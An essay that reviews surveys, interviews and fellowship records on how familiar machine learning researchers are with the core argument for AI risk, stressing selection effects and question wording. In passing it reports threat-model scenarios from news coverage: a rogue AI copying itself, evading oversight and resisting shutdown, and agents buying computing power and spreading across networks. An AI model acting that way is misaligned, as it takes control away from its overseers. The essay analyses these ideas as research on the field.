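Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. In Gates's interviews, senior researchers were somewhat more likely to have heard of alignment. Both findings could be true, since a professor may have heard of the subject and dismissed it years ago. Hobbhahn suggests other reasons for the dismissiveness, including that professors have seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing and may not have been inclined to take a PhD student's word for it.

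In Hobbhahn's conversations, even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many were more interested in describing their existing research as safety work than in changing it, which is understandable for a PhD student who needs to publish. He stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers work on AI safety. He also learned not to open with extinction, because people took him less seriously when he did. Readers in the study by Gates and Burns had made similar complaints.

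### Why applicants can't stand for the field

Arkose and Hobbhahn mostly approached people who hadn't asked to hear about AI risk. Courses and fellowships select from people who apply, which greatly affects what their records show.

Suppose there are 10,000 machine learning researchers and 20% of them know the core argument for AI risk. Of those who know the argument, 5% apply to an AI safety fellowship, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The fellowship gets 100 applications from the first group and 40 from the second, so 71% of its applicants know the argument. Someone who took the applicants as a sample of the field would overestimate familiarity by 51 percentage points.

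Changes over time can mislead as well. The table shows the first round and two possible second rounds.

| | Researchers who know the argument | Share of them who apply | Share of the rest who apply | Applicants who know the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 71% |
| Second round, if the field learns more | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 87% |
| Second round, if the fellowship advertises more widely | 20% | 5% | 2% | 38% |

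If the fellowship advertises to newcomers, familiarity among its applicants falls by almost half although nobody in the field has forgotten anything.

The example also shows when a change among applicants can be trusted. In the first two rows, people who know the argument are ten times as likely to apply as those who don't, so the odds of knowing it are ten times as high among applicants as in the field. From the first row to the second, the odds rise from 20:80 to 40:60 in the field and from 100:40 to 200:30 among applicants, a factor of about 2.7 in both cases. So if the two groups' relative willingness to apply stays constant, which is hard to ensure, the change in odds among applicants matches the change in the field, even if nobody knows the tenfold figure.

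### What courses and fellowships publish

The best data on what participants had already read come from a summer course for undergraduates run by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes the 63 students who graduated. Before the course, 66% had read a book on AI safety, 29% had completed a reading group on the subject and 90% had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Fewer had taken an online course in machine learning (48%) than had read a book on AI safety.

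The figures exclude the 41 people who dropped out, and few of the graduates were established researchers. But even in this well-read group, 44 of the 63 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important, so their views could evidently still change after they had read a book. Woodside thought the course should have included more counterarguments, which might have made the result less lopsided.

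Other programmes publish more about where people came from than about what they knew. BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety, and Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that about 51% of applications to one of them came through a recommendation. Among the people BlueDot accepted, the figure was 60%. A fifth of those accepted came through the effective altruism community and 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in that movement. 8% found the course through a web search. These figures are good evidence of how people found the course, and they suggest that many had at least heard a friend's version of the argument before they arrived, but Jones gives no figures for what they had read.

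Programmes then select a second time when they choose among applicants. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course on LessWrong but only 14% of those who came from LinkedIn adverts. If equal numbers had applied from each, 82% of those accepted would have come from LessWrong. Jones suspected that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had already thought about how to contribute. BlueDot says strong applicants to its technical course can name the specific risks that concern them, and it sends newcomers to an introductory course first.

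Fellowships have higher entry standards. MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, accepted 15% of its 429 applicants for winter 2023–24. It told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished BlueDot's alignment course, but encouraged others to apply too. ARENA, a technical training programme in London, advertises mainly through AI safety channels and 80,000 Hours because it wants people who already know something about the subject. ARENA surveys participants about their technical skills when they arrive. In summer 2026, they rated themselves an average of 3.0 out of 10 for reinforcement learning, but the published results include no question about the arguments for AI risk.

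#### The closest thing to a test

MATS asked all its summer 2026 applicants about their earlier involvement in AI safety and how long it had lasted. It also asked them to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched MATS's own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers about 2,200 people. The bottom fifth averaged 40.5 on the ranking question and the top fifth 94.8, which implies an average of about 69 for everyone.

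This question is the closest thing in these records to a test of applicants, but the score reflects agreement as well as knowledge. A well-informed sceptic such as Thorstad might score low, while a newcomer who had looked up what MATS cares about could score high. The analysis also doesn't report what a random ranking would score, so it's hard to say how bad 40.5 is.

The number of types of AI safety activity applicants had done only weakly predicted whether mentors wanted them. In pairs of one applicant whom mentors shortlisted and one whom they didn't, the shortlisted applicant had the higher ranking score about 65% of the time, but had done more types of activity only about 53% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. MATS's explanation is that a simple count can't distinguish serious involvement from a few superficial courses. The same problem would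 affect any survey that measures familiarity by counting the courses people have taken.

MATS hasn't published how many applicants had no earlier involvement. It got usable answers from 1,235 people about how long they had been involved. The other 968 can't all be counted as newcomers, because they include people whose long answers the analysis software couldn't interpret. A fault in the form also swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes, so the details of what many people had done are unreliable.

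### What newcomers say they lack

Programme records can also show which gaps people notice in their own knowledge. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a forum post from December 2022, combines several datasets, including a survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Academics who answered that survey in early 2021 were much more interested than people in industry in reading lists, overviews and ideas for research problems, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships.

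The post originally described these respondents as people AI Safety Support had already worked with. Someone who had worked on the survey corrected this in the comments, saying that the organisation had distributed it as widely as it could and that perhaps half of the answers came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His viewers have probably heard the core risk case already, so their requests reflect the needs of interested people rather than of researchers in general. The commenter also recalled that many respondents, somewhere between 20% and 70%, had asked for help that already existed.

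The post also reanalyses AI Impacts' 2022 survey of conference authors. Respondents who had thought more about advanced AI or its social effects were more likely to want more safety research, but, as with Field's correlations, they may have thought more about these subjects because they were already worried.

### Changes from round to round

Applications have grown quickly. According to ARENA, about 330 people applied to its fifth round, 280 to its sixth and 370 to its seventh, which began in January 2026. The eighth, a few months later, attracted 571. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for the first of the five rounds it covers and 2,210 for the latest, in summer 2026. These numbers show growing interest in AI safety careers, but not that a larger share of researchers knows the arguments, since the field itself has grown and more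 people may have heard that it pays.

The composition of these groups is harder to compare. In ARENA's seventh round, three of the 29 participants were "AI safety researchers". In the eighth, eight of the 26 were in "AI safety work or fellowships", a category that includes people who had just finished another programme. Participants in the eighth round may have had more AI safety experience, but part of the increase could come from the broader category.

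In MATS's figures, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28% over four rounds and then apparently dropped to 8% in the fifth. The percentages for that round add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from the table, and many of them could have doctorates. The accompanying text also says that the share with bachelor's degrees has grown, but the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%. The drop in doctorates is probably a recording error, so it is not good evidence that the field is reaching less senior people.

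Recruitment also changes over time. Arkose's response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a new director took over the calls. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already written to its most promising contacts and partly because the new director worked in a time zone less convenient for Americans. If people on later calls knew less about AI safety than people on earlier ones, the order of the mailing list alone could explain the difference. BlueDot rebuilt its website in early 2024 and changed its application form while people were still applying. Hobbhahn found academics much easier to talk to in 2022 than three years earlier. He thought AI progress was one reason, but he had also become more senior and better at explaining the subject.

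MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Repeat applicants have had at least one more round to learn the arguments, so if their share grew, average familiarity would rise even if each year's newcomers knew no more than the previous year's.

A programme could avoid most of these problems with little effort. It could ask every applicant the same open question each year, such as why an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and have someone mark the answers without knowing which year they came from. It could then publish the results for first-time applicants only, broken down by how they heard of the programme. A few hundred answers a year would reveal a large change.

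## Whether familiarity has risen since 2022

More machine learning researchers have probably heard the arguments for AI risk than in early 2022, when 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of "AI alignment". But nobody seems to have repeated that measurement, so it's hard to say how many more. There is less evidence that researchers understand the arguments better. Most of the newer studies cover what worries researchers or what they want done, and someone can answer questions about either without knowing the main arguments for AI risk.

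### What a fair comparison needs

A fair before-and-after comparison puts the same question to the same kind of people and recruits them in the same way. These are the pairs of studies that come nearest to it:

| Pair | Same question? | Same population? | Same recruitment? | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023: Russell's problem is at least moderately important | Yes | Nearly (two venues, then six) | Nearly | 82% to 86% |
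| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, and Field, after ChatGPT: two lowest familiarity ratings | No (AI safety research, then the alignment problem) | Partly | No | 28% to 33% |
| Gates, 2022, and Arkose, 2023–25: no knowledge of AI safety | No (never heard the term, then a judgement by staff) | Nearly | No | 24% to 46% |

The difference in the last row is much more likely to come from the different ways of measuring than from a real increase. Taken at face value, it would mean that the share of authors who knew nothing about AI safety almost doubled after ChatGPT came out.

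Only the question about Russell's statement kept its wording, and it is about importance, not familiarity. The same two surveys also included questions about how much respondents had already thought about advanced AI. If the wording of those questions matched, comparing the answers would come closer to measuring familiarity than anything in the table.

Somebody could also put Gates's question to a new random sample of authors, but the 2022 figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, which would limit what the comparison could show. If 1,000 people answered and the result was near 50%, the new margin would be about 3 points, but the margin on the difference would be √(9.8² + 3.1²), or still about 10. A rise from 41% to 50% would fall within that margin, though a rise to 70% would be clear.

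Another difficulty is that "alignment" has become a more common word. In early 2022 researchers met it mostly in writing about AI risk. Companies now use it for training chatbots to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, so a researcher could know the word from work without having come across the core argument for AI risk. Asking the same question about alignment again would therefore overstate the increase in familiarity with that argument.

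### How a growing field can hide learning

Suppose a conference had 1,000 authors in 2022, who rated their familiarity with the core risk case at 2.0 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. By 2025 every one of them knows more, and their average has risen to 2.5. The conference has also gained 1,500 new authors, whose average is 1.6.

| | Number of authors | Average in 2022 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
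| Earlier authors | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| New authors | 1,500 | – | 1.6 |
| Everyone in 2025 | 2,500 | – | 1.96 |

The new average is (1,000 × 2.5 + 1,500 × 1.6)/2,500, or 1.96. Surveys of random samples in both years would show no improvement, or even a slight decline, although nobody had forgotten anything.

The average can also rise when the earlier authors have learned nothing. If the new authors had arrived with an average of 2.5, because they had grown up with chatbots and arguments about them, they would have raised the overall average to 2.3.

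The invented conference grows about as fast as NeurIPS and ICML did. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts accepted papers at ten venues. By its count, NeurIPS and ICML together accepted 3,517 papers in 2021, the year from which both Gates and AI Impacts drew their 2022 samples, and 8,616 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate and all the earlier ones stayed, about 59% of authors in 2025 would be new. The true share could be lower if each author now writes more papers, or higher if many of the earlier authors have left.

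Researchers who stop publishing can also distort the average. For example, a researcher who joins an AI company may hear a lot about AI risk there but stop publishing, and so drop off the lists these studies sample from.

The overall average measures how well informed the field is today, but not whether researchers have been learning. A survey could measure both by asking people for the year of their first conference paper and reporting each group separately.

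### What researchers had a chance to hear

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made advanced AI seem closer, but the arguments about its dangers reached the news separately. In March 2023, Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others called for a pause in giant AI experiments in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Its signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter also covered propaganda and jobs, so a person could have signed it without thinking much about losing control of AI. That May, a one-sentence statement by researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that thousands of researchers signed that year's public letters.

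In 2026 many of the warnings came from the AI companies themselves, mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In June, Anthropic warned that this might be close and could make it easier for people to lose control of AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count.

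The signatures are hard to use as evidence of familiarity. Not every employee is a researcher, and a count of signatories doesn't show what share of the staff agreed or how many had heard the arguments. Signatories also gave different reasons for signing in their published comments. John Schulman wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, while Laura Weidinger wrote about governance, safety and the public interest.

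The story became much bigger in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that his post went viral. Chivers (2026) covered the resignation on 9 September in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. The same day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) told general readers that a powerful rogue AI might copy itself, evade oversight and resist shutdown.

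Another article from that day, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), quotes an essay in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. In 2022, computer scientists at Stanford had needed a special talk, given by Gates, to hear nearly the same points.

Several researchers also gave the press their own estimates of the danger. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with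 no time limit given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these numbers would make no sense, because they rest on different assumptions and come from people who chose to speak out. They are also weak evidence of whether familiarity has spread, because some of the people warning the public were already specialists. For example, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano shares the fears about self-improvement, but he had already given one of the talks that Gates and Burns tested on researchers in 2022.

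On 28 September a group of prominent researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). According to a Korean news story, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), their paper had 22 authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They expected AI to be able to automate most complex AI research projects, including ones that take people months, within two years. They also warned that losing control of AI could, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction.

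By October 2026, a researcher who followed the news could hardly have missed the conclusion of the core risk case, but could more easily have missed the reasoning behind it. For example, if AI improves itself quickly, people have less time to notice that something is wrong, but that doesn't explain why a system with the wrong goals would resist correction.

### The finding that 3% worry most about existential risk

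For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Intelligibberish reported the result in April 2026 under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, which seemed to show that all this publicity had made little impression on the field. The survey question was much narrower than the headline suggests, because it covered only each researcher's greatest worry.

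The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The researchers emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI-related preprints posted since January 2020, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers were analysed are 4.3% of those emailed.

This is a broader group than the conference authors in the other surveys. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and a quarter of respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI.

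The open question got 3,718 written answers. The team sorted them into 51 categories, and an answer could go into as many as three. These are the four largest categories, those closest to the core risk case, and one other:

| Main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
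| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Someone whose main worry was that AI might not share human goals could have been counted under "alignment and control" instead of "existential risk". Between 4.0% and 7.4% of the answers fall into at least one of those two categories, depending on how many fall into both. Adding the three other related categories brings the total to at most 12%. Existential risk is therefore a minority worry on any reasonable count, though 3% is the lowest figure one could choose.

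No category was large. By the headline's logic, only about 1% of AI researchers worry about environmental harm and 91% aren't worried about misinformation.

The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. In the paper, 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. Karanam, one of the team, went further in the title of an article for a general audience, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. According to the April headline, the other 97% don't worry at all. Intelligibberish then added the mistaken claim from Field's abstract that only 21% of researchers have heard of instrumental convergence, and concluded that most researchers "haven't studied the question", which neither figure supports.

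The headline also appeared nearly two years after the survey. Tech Brew (2025) had already pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The survey can't show what researchers thought in 2026 or how they responded to that year's warnings.

### How 3% and 86% can both be right

In 2023, 86% of conference authors called Russell's problem at least moderately important. This is compatible with the 3%, because the 86% comes from a question that presented the problem and asked people to judge it, while the 3% comes from one that asked them to name a single worry of their own.

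If 17% of researchers count existential risk among five serious worries, and each names one of the five at random, 3.4% will name existential risk. If they have ten worries each, the same 3.4% would result from 34% of researchers taking it seriously. But people don't choose at random. A researcher who thinks AI is certain to spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of ending humanity (the median estimate among conference authors) might well name misinformation.

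The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues contains an example of the same effect. Respondents were given a list of possible negative impacts, and the use of people's data without consent was among the three they ticked most often. But when the same people had to write down their greatest worry, only 4.0% of the answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data.

Comparing results across the two kinds of question can be misleading. In a 2022 survey of 327 people from the Association for Computational Linguistics, a society for language researchers, 36% agreed with a prompted statement that AI could plausibly lead to a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. The difference in wording alone could account for most of the gap between that figure and the 3% from 2024, so the gap is not good evidence that concern fell during the years when the public letters appeared. Wording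 mattered even within the 2022 survey, where some respondents said they would have agreed with a less extreme statement, according to IFLScience.

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer their approach because asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the AI Impacts questions. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn what researchers care about most. But an open question is a poor way to find out what they think of a particular argument, since most people will write about something else.

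It is an even worse way to find out whether researchers know the argument. One respondent wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", mentioned HAL 9000 and Skynet, and then expressed worry about how people use much less intelligent systems. The answer is listed under "malicious use". This person had plainly heard some version of the idea and dismissed it, but the 3% figure does not reflect that.

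Researchers' worries varied with their expectations of AI, as they had in Gates's interviews. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable gave an answer about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was a more common answer among those who did not think AGI was inevitable (10% against 2%).

### Interviews about automating AI research

In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Gates's interviews with randomly chosen conference authors. The nearest newer study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was about AI that does AI research. Seven of the people worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry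 or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Twenty-three were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, at least as speculation, and the other two disliked the term. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

It would be tempting to set this beside the 41% from 2022 and conclude that researchers had caught up. But the interviewees were about as far from a random sample as one could get:

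- **Published work (7 people):** Field and colleagues searched for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion" and wrote to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or argued about such scenarios.
- **Conference workshops (8 people):** These had taken part in workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision.
- **Personal networks (10 people):** Some came through contacts from MATS, the research programme, and others because earlier interviewees recommended them as people who might have thought deeply about the subject or disagree.

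The interviewers invited 182 people and only 25 agreed to talk. Anyone who found the subject silly had an obvious reason to decline. The interviewers also defined "intelligence explosion" for each person when the term first came up, so being able to discuss it doesn't prove that anyone knew it beforehand.

The number 20 is itself somewhat uncertain, because Field and colleagues used the AI model Claude to sort the participants' positions for their charts, and one person labelled the themes in the transcripts. Their summary lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but they counted it in only six transcripts. The concern that automated research would make every other AI risk worse came up in 18, and the concern that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it came up in 17.

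Neither of those concerns requires an AI that resists being switched off. A government could lose control of AI just by acting too slowly. So even these well-informed people may have known the argument about speed better than instrumental convergence, and the study doesn't show whether they could have explained the latter.

Some people were concerned without accepting the whole scenario. Twenty called automated research a severe risk, and 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, such as whether there would be enough computing power or good data. At least 11 people must therefore have done both. They seem to have weighed the argument and found parts of it convincing, a level of engagement that most of the larger surveys can't measure.

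#### The gap between companies and universities

Every interviewee from the leading companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement with colleagues. One said that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. The academics interviewed had often given such scenarios little thought. A PhD student said "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem", and another said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

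If this is typical, familiarity may have risen quickly inside a few companies and slowly elsewhere. Surveys of conference authors would mostly miss the increase, because most of their respondents are academics. But the company staff in the study may already have been well informed in 2022. Some of them said that people who already believe in transformative AI tend to leave universities for these companies, which could widen the gap in familiarity between the two even if no individual became more familiar with the arguments.

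Countries may also differ, though the evidence is only a few impressions. A professor from China said that people there mostly don't believe in an intelligence explosion and that Chinese companies want to make money from applications. A PhD student contrasted scepticism in Europe with the mindset of Silicon Valley.

### Hearing, understanding and accepting

Since 2022, more researchers may have heard the arguments, more may understand them, and more may accept them, but these shares need not rise together. Suppose 40% of researchers had heard the core risk case in 2022 and half of those, or 20% of all researchers, could explain it. If 90% have heard it now and 30% of all researchers can explain it, the share who understand it has grown by half. But among those who say they have heard it, the share who can explain it has fallen from one in two to one in three, so saying they have heard it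 is now weaker evidence that they understand it.

The most plausible change is that more researchers have heard the arguments, though this hasn't been properly measured. Researchers read the same news as everyone else, and by late 2026 it was full of AI specialists talking about extinction. Machine learning researchers are unlikely to have missed this, although one company researcher in the 2025 interviews thought academics were "less clued in" than many politicians.

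Understanding has probably risen too, but the evidence is weak. Field's survey and Arkose's calls both found low familiarity, and neither has an earlier figure for comparison. Both also predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, which gave researchers more reason to look up the arguments.

Conference authors' opinion of Russell's argument had hardly changed by October 2023, but it may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The significance of that majority depends on whom the survey reached, since conference authors and people already interested in safety could answer very differently. The majority also combines people who would like a somewhat slower pace with people who want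 development to end.

Even if a representative survey found that most researchers favour slowing down, it would not show that most accept the core risk case. Some might be worried about jobs, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies. Others might have become worried because Hinton and Bengio are, without being able to say why an AI would resist correction. Trusting people with more knowledge is often sensible, but it can make acceptance rise faster than understanding, especially a few weeks after famous scientists have been in the news.
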